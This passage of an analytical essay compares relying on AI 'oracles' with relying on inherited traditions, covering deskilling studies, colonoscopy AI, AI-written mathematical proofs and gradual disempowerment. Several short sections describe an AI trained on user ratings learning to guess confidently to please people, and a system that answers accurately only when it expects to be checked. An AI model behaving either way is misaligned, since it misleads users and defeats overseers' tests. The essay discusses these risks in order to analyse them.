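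This experiment does not show that anyone lost a skill they had before. The control group had more practice at working alone, and some people may have given up because they were annoyed at losing the help. The experiment also does not show how long the difference lasts.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles in three phases, with a simulated assistant available for part of the time. People asked for more help when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask, which would explain some of the difference. Later skill was more closely related to how much people reasoned for themselves while they had the assistant than to how often they asked for help.

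The design of the assistant seems to matter. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made people less likely to take answers straight from the AI, and concludes that the loss of skill depends on how people use the AI. In earlier studies, assistants that gave hints instead of answers prevented this loss, but their users did not end up more skilled than people who never had an AI. Tutoring may be different, since *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class.

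The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 study at several centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of cases before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

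The study was observational and included only 19 doctors. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial found that AI of this kind did not help doctors detect more.

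If the doctors did get worse, neither they nor their patients would easily have noticed. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma goes home with a normal result, and any cancer may take years to appear. The drop in detection was discovered because the centres still did some colonoscopies without AI and kept records of both kinds.

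## Whether past reliance shows that depending on an AI oracle is survivable

A hospital that used AI in every colonoscopy would have no figures from which to notice such a drop in detection. Someone who finds this worry overdone could reply that people have nearly always relied on things they did not understand, and have managed. In full, the reply runs as follows:

1. People have long depended on know-how that they could not explain.
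2. They survived.
3. An AI oracle's answers resemble that know-how in the ways that mattered for survival.
4. So people can survive depending on an oracle.

Step 1 is broadly true, though many people understood part of what they did, as the Tukanoan cooks do. Step 2 is true of humanity, and of any society that survived long enough for anthropologists to study it, but not of many individuals. Humanity survived the age of sail, but scurvy killed over two million sailors. So the conclusion is only about the survival of whole societies. A mother deciding whether to follow an oracle's advice about her child's fever would also need to know the risk to her child.

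Even this limited conclusion depends on step 3.

### Dennett's conditions and Zittrain's debts

An idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett makes step 3 plausible. According to WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, he thought that Charles Darwin and the computing pioneer Alan Turing had in a way both discovered that competence does not require comprehension. Natural selection produces wings without understanding flight, and a calculator multiplies without knowing what a number is. A tradition that removes cyanide looks like another example, and so does an AI.

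Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thought to machines, as long as people don't fool themselves about what the machines understand and keep their own skills from wasting away. He thought both conditions would be hard to meet, because each step towards dependence makes sense on its own. For example, it is sensible to use a calculator for long sums, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a lawsuit. He feared that this would end with "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

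He was thinking of programs like IBM's Watson, and "clueless" is a poor description of systems that now tackle research problems in mathematics. But people can still give a system more authority than its competence justifies. Those who have seen it do brilliant mathematics may trust its advice on nutrition, which nobody has tested, much as they may take medical advice from a famous athlete.

In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain compares relying on unexplained answers to borrowing money: people get the benefit now and owe the explanation later, though sometimes they never find it. He thinks some of this debt is well worth taking on, and that only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He worries about how the debts add up, and about an AI that keeps being right and ends up "becoming an Oracle to which we cannot help but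 to return".

Neither essay compares AI with tradition. That comparison has to deal with several differences, and not all of them favour tradition.

### Answers that nobody has tried

A tradition gives the same answer to the same problem each time. By the time most households in the bean valley used ash, people had tried it in hundreds of jars. An oracle, like a diviner, gives each question its own answer. People can build a record of the oracle's performance, but the answer they have just received may be one that nobody has ever acted on.

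Suppose people check 300 of an oracle's answers and find no serious mistakes. An oracle that made a serious mistake 1% of the time would pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the test does not quite rule out a 1% rate. At that rate, someone who asked 1,000 questions a year would get about ten seriously wrong answers.

This estimate also holds only for questions like the ones people checked. Zittrain compares people who trust a consistently accurate system to a chicken that expects the kindly farmer to keep bringing feed. He describes students who altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that no person would notice, yet Google's image program labeled it guacamole with complete certainty. They also painted a plastic turtle that the program classified as a rifle from every angle. That program is old, and a modern chatbot can explain how to tell a cat from guacamole, but the examples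 show that people can't tell from a high average score where a system makes mistakes.

Zittrain adds that a theory gives people early warning, because they notice when it stops fitting what they observe. That is true of a roughly correct theory, but the doctors on Scott's first expedition could adjust their theory of tainted meat to explain any failure.

Many traditions were tested no better than an oracle's advice would be. Generations of mothers threw away colostrum without learning that it protected their babies, so a practice can be very old and still untested. An oracle that answers the same kind of question thousands of times a day could build up in a month a record that would take a village centuries, if someone tracks what happens to the people who follow its advice.

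### One source for everybody

Most traditions were local, so their failures were too. The Fore funerals were a disaster for the Fore but did not spread kuru across the world.

Suppose 1,000 villages each have their own way of preparing food, and each village's method has a 1% chance per generation of failing badly enough to destroy the village. On average, ten villages disappear per generation, and the rest can take in the survivors and learn from what happened. Now suppose all the villages follow the same oracle, which has a 1% chance per generation of giving advice that destroys them all. The average loss is still ten villages per generation, but the losses now come all at once, after what may be many generations without any. Over 100 generations, the chance of losing every village is 63%.

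People had begun to lose this protection long before AI. One navy bought limes for its whole fleet, and one government told farmers across Bali when to plant. In both cases, people elsewhere still followed the older practice, or some still remembered it.

People can compare oracles made by different companies. Suppose two oracles each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of questions, and when they agree they are right 99% of the time. But companies may train their systems on similar text and in similar ways. If each oracle shares half of its mistakes with the other, they agree on 90% of questions and are right about 94% of the time when they do. A user who sees them agree can't tell whether their mistakes are independent, just as a newcomer to a village can't tell whether 40 cooks tested a method or learned it from one grandmother.

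Using several systems also creates new problems. In 2011 a biologist found two sellers on Amazon asking about $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary used book about flies. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Together these rules raised the prices by about 27% a day, enough to take a $50 book to $1.7 million in about six weeks. Each rule made sense for the seller that used it. Zittrain tells the story to suggest what could happen when thousands of far less transparent systems respond to one another. The fly book's pricing did no harm, and the biologist explained it with simple arithmetic. Explaining it would be much harder if both sellers used machine learning.

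### Training towards a target

Companies train an AI towards a target, such as high ratings from users, whereas ash and a rule against eating barracuda have no aims. If the target differs even slightly from the truth, the AI can learn to please people instead of informing them.

An invented example shows when this would happen. Suppose users give one point to an answer they believe, none to an answer they catch being wrong, and 0.6 to an honest "I don't know". On hard questions, the system's guesses are right half the time. If users catch a share *c* of the wrong guesses, a guess earns 1 − 0.5*c* points on average. When *c* is below 0.8, this is more than the 0.6 for "I don't know", so training on the ratings rewards guessing. When the subject is a recipe whose harm takes years to appear, users catch almost none of the mistakes, and a confident guess averages nearly one point.

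Traditions can also drift towards whatever impresses people, as healers' performances do when nobody can tell whether the cures work. But it takes generations of apprentices to perfect a performance, while a company can quickly train a system on a great many ratings.

A more worrying possibility is that training could produce a system with unintended goals that answers accurately when somebody is likely to check and less accurately otherwise. No tradition can do this. Lime frees the niacin in maize whether or not anyone is measuring it, so measurements taken on one day apply to the next. Measurements of an AI carry over in this way only if the system cannot distinguish the tests from ordinary use.

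Companies can reduce the first problem by training systems on verified results. This is easiest in subjects such as mathematics, where checking a result takes little effort.

### How fast mistakes spread

Suppose some advice causes an illness that takes ten years to appear. If the number of people following it doubles every 25 years, as it might for a tradition that is spreading well, about 1.3 times as many people are following it when the first cases appear as when it began. If the number doubles every year, as it could for a popular app, there are 1,024 times as many. The advice is equally harmful to each person in both cases, but in the second, almost all of its victims have already followed it before anyone knows of the harm.

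Fast change is an advantage when harm shows quickly. In the bean valley, if a mould began ruining the ash users' beans, the custom would take about 12 generations to reverse. A company that found a similar mistake in its oracle could change the answer for every user overnight. So the danger depends on how fast the advice spreads compared with how long the harm takes to appear, and it is greatest for slow harms like konzo.

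Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, expect AI agents to introduce evolutionary dynamics "unprecedented in human cultural history". They also argue that as AI gets better at describing a culture, it will get worse at predicting how that culture will change, because the same systems are changing it. If this theoretical claim is right, the long record of traditions is a weak guide to the future.

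### Where the skill is

A Tukanoan woman who cannot explain why her method of processing cassava works can still use it and teach it to her daughter, without permission or electricity. An oracle's answers can become know-how of this kind. If an oracle had suggested the wetting method for cassava flour, the cooks who adopted it could have kept using it after the oracle shut down, as with any other tradition.

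Depending on an answer, which people have long lived with, is therefore different from depending on a supply of new answers. Someone who asks an oracle each morning what to plant or which medicine to take learns no method she could use without it. She may have no choice but to keep asking if people cannot learn the strategy behind the answers, as Brinkmann and colleagues say of AlphaFold.

Dennett described the loss of skill as "use it or lose it", and he thought people would be helpless if their machines shut down. In the model by Zhong and colleagues, each person does best by letting AI do most of the work, so a skill could disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Zittrain argues that relying on unexplained answers gives power to whoever designs the system that produces them, much as debt gives lenders power over borrowers.

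Modern people already depend on skills they lack. Hardly anyone who takes insulin could make it, but the manufacturer employs people who know how, and other firms could learn. Zittrain remarks that a conjuring trick at least has a conjurer who knows the secret, whereas nobody knows how a machine-learning system arrives at a particular answer.

An AI oracle is safer than a craft in one respect, because it can be copied exactly. In Henrich's model, skill decays because learners copy their master imperfectly, so a small population can lose it. If libraries or governments in several countries kept working copies of the oracle, along with the computers to run them, it would be harder to lose than Tasmanian bone points were. Zittrain proposes a similar public escrow for the data and algorithms of widely used systems. A preserved oracle would still have no information about a new disease or a changed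 climate.

### Asking for reasons

People can ask a tradition's followers what it is for, but the followers may not know. A Fijian mother, for example, may say that pregnant women avoid shark because it gives babies rough skin. When Zittrain wrote, machine-learning systems generally could not explain their answers in terms that people could follow. Today's chatbots readily offer explanations and will answer as many follow-up questions as people ask.

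This is a real advantage, but the explanation may be as unrelated to the answer as rough skin is to ciguatera. The test used on the Hadza bow-makers works here too. The user can ask the oracle to predict the effect of a change, then make the change and see whether the prediction was right. Wrapping one jar in a blanket would refute an oracle that repeated the grandmother's theory about ash. If the predictions hold up, the user has learned something she can apply without the oracle.

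### Checking answers without understanding them

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm it without knowing how the oracle found the factors. Traditions of food preparation had no such check.

Mathematicians are now trying something similar on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

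Such checks matter because people cannot easily check proofs themselves. An AI can write a proof in hours, while experts may need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI attempted ten research problems in February and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". With Lean, a person needs to trust the small program that does the checking and read the statement being proved, but can skip the proof itself, however long it is.

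Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156 of the 372. OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) says the withdrawals came after someone found a sign error in a proof. Leech and his co-authors think repairs are normal in research mathematics, which seems fair. But these are only the mistakes that people found in a few days, and OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the collection does not show how often the model is wrong.

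A Lean certificate also leaves a gap, because it proves the statement somebody typed into the computer, which may differ from the question mathematicians asked. Suppose they want to know whether every machine of a certain type eventually stops, and the Lean version accidentally adds two conditions that no machine can meet together. The statement is then true because it applies to no machine, and the computer will accept a one-line proof of it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

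This gap has already caused confusion. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean certificate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the result may well be true, but a mathematician who studies the paper would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

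Outsiders cannot check some AI results. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically sound. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, everyone else has only the company's word, much as a villager has only the diviner's word for what the cracks in a bone mean.

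Mathematicians at a meeting in London that month also complained that AI companies were producing papers "almost impenetrable to human minds". OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. People can still learn which statements are true from a proof that nobody follows. But such a proof helps them less with the next problem, and many mathematicians wanted a proof for the understanding it would give them.

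Few questions outside mathematics and computing can be checked this way. An engineer could have a computer verify a proof that a bridge will stand under certain loads, but she would still need to measure whether the steel and the wind behave as the equations in the proof assume.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Medicine has a weaker check that applies much more widely, which is to compare people who take a drug with people who do not. Lind tested oranges and lemons in much the same way. The comparison requires no knowledge of how a drug works, so it let doctors prescribe modafinil and aspirin safely without that knowledge. According to its leaflet, nobody knows how modafinil keeps people awake. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates the explanation of how it works to 1995, though John Vane had found the main part by 1971.

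A trial can miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a certain side effect, the drug could still cause it in one person in 1,000, which is 1,000 people if a million take the drug. Trials also usually test one drug at a time, though patients may take several. Zittrain argues that testing becomes unmanageable as drugs of unknown mechanism multiply, because the number of combinations grows so fast. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs and over a million combinations of any size. In practice, he says, people discover the bad combinations after the drugs are on the market.

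Oracles are harder to test in this way than drugs. A drug trial tests the same chemical that later patients will take, but an oracle gives each person different advice. A trial of an oracle would have to compare people who can consult it with people who can't, and would show only whether its advice helps on average. That would be good enough for many purposes, since patients choose doctors on weaker evidence. But companies replace their models often, so by the end of a five-year trial, nobody will be using the model it tested.

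### When culture no longer needs people

The differences so far concern an oracle's answers, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a broader problem they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because of "societal systems' reliance on human participation to function". A ruler needs soldiers and taxpayers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, the systems may stop serving people's interests even if no AI seizes power.

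Kulveit and colleagues argue that there was a limit to how harmful culture could become, because customs and ideas could spread only through people. One that damaged its followers too badly would run out of followers. AI can now write, recommend and pass on ideas without a person in between. They also expect culture to change too fast for societies to develop "antibodies", meaning ways of resisting harmful ideas.

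The model of how remedies spread by display illustrates the limit. Each user passes a remedy to *c* / (*r* + *e* + *g* + *m*) others, and the remedy spreads if this figure is above one. Suppose a useless remedy with the earlier numbers, *c* = 12, *r* = 6, *e* = 0 and *g* = 4, also kills its users at a rate of 4 a year (*m* = 4). Each user passes it to 12 / (6 + 4 + 4) = 0.86 others, so it dies out. Now suppose a machine keeps showing the remedy to others in place of each user who dies. Deaths then no longer slow its spread, and the figure rises to 12 / (6 + 4) = 1.2, the same as for a useless remedy that kills no one.

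This limit never protected people very well. It did not help the women whom the Onabasulu forbade to eat fresh meat, because a custom can keep plenty of followers while making half of them miserable. The Fore lost a great many women before an outside government banned their funeral custom. But the limit matters for step 2 of the argument. If humanity survived its bad traditions partly because the worst of them died with their followers, its survival is weak evidence that it would also survive ideas that no longer need followers.

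Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse but ignore feedback that would limit it. People respond to what they think a technology means for them, and they organise, protest and demand laws. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. If he is right, the faster countries could compare themselves with the slower ones, a comparison people lacked in many of the worst cases in history.

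History supports him in part. The Balinese farmers were right to resist the planting order, but officials took about ten years to agree, and the farmers could go back to the old schedule mainly because they were the ones planting the rice. Poor southerners with pellagra had much less power over the mills and the cotton economy. Resistance tends to work when somebody needs the people who resist, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to weaken. Jedlička could answer that the conflict may come early, while people are still needed. But he also argues that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval, so an early conflict would not be reassuring either. People who lose a job know it at once, but they may be slow to object to changes in culture, because culture shapes what they want.

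Neither side has measured how much culture benefits people because it depends on them. Until someone does, the argument gives us a reason to doubt that the past is a good guide, but we can't use it to estimate the danger.

### Conditions for surviving an oracle

The histories of particular traditions suggest what protected their followers and what was missing when that protection failed. People could create some of the same conditions when relying on an AI oracle.

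| Condition | Where traditions lacked it | What would supply it for an oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can see or measure the results | Chronic cyanide poisoning | Proofs, measurements or trials before many people act on the answers |
| Others do things differently | Colostrum, where every mother in a village threw it away | Independent rivals, and some people who work without AI |
| The practice spreads no faster than its harm appears | The fleet-wide switch from lemons to limes | Release in stages, with longer stages where harm is slow |
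| People can go back | Burke and Wills, who had no other food | Practising the old skills and keeping copies of the model |
| The practice cannot adapt to being tested | Healers whose performances improve while their cures don't | Tests that look to the system like ordinary questions |
| Harmful ideas lose their followers | Customs that harm some followers and spare the rest | Nothing that the oracle's makers can build in |

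The first four mostly require money and patience. Hospitals could do a fixed share of colonoscopies without AI and compare the results. A health service could try an oracle's dietary advice in ten towns before recommending it everywhere, as ten bean-keeping households might give up an old custom to test it for a hundred. But whoever runs a test pays for information that everybody can use. Each hospital would therefore rather leave the comparison to others, and a company that releases its oracle in stages may lose customers to one that doesn't.

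Testing a system that may behave differently when tested is a research problem that waiting alone will not solve. The last condition depends on how much of its work a society hands to machines, which is a decision for voters and governments.

Zittrain proposes a "balance sheet" of intellectual debt that records where people use unexplained answers, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first. He suggests that health advice would need an entry, while a pizza recipe hardly would. Most traditions lost this information. If the first cook who let cassava dough stand had recorded whether she did it to improve the taste or to prevent illness, Henrich and his critics would have much less to argue about. For an oracle's advice, the record could include the date, the model version, the conditions in which people had tested the answer, and the harm that would show it was wrong. A cook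 in a drought year could then see that nobody had tried the method on roots as poisonous as hers.
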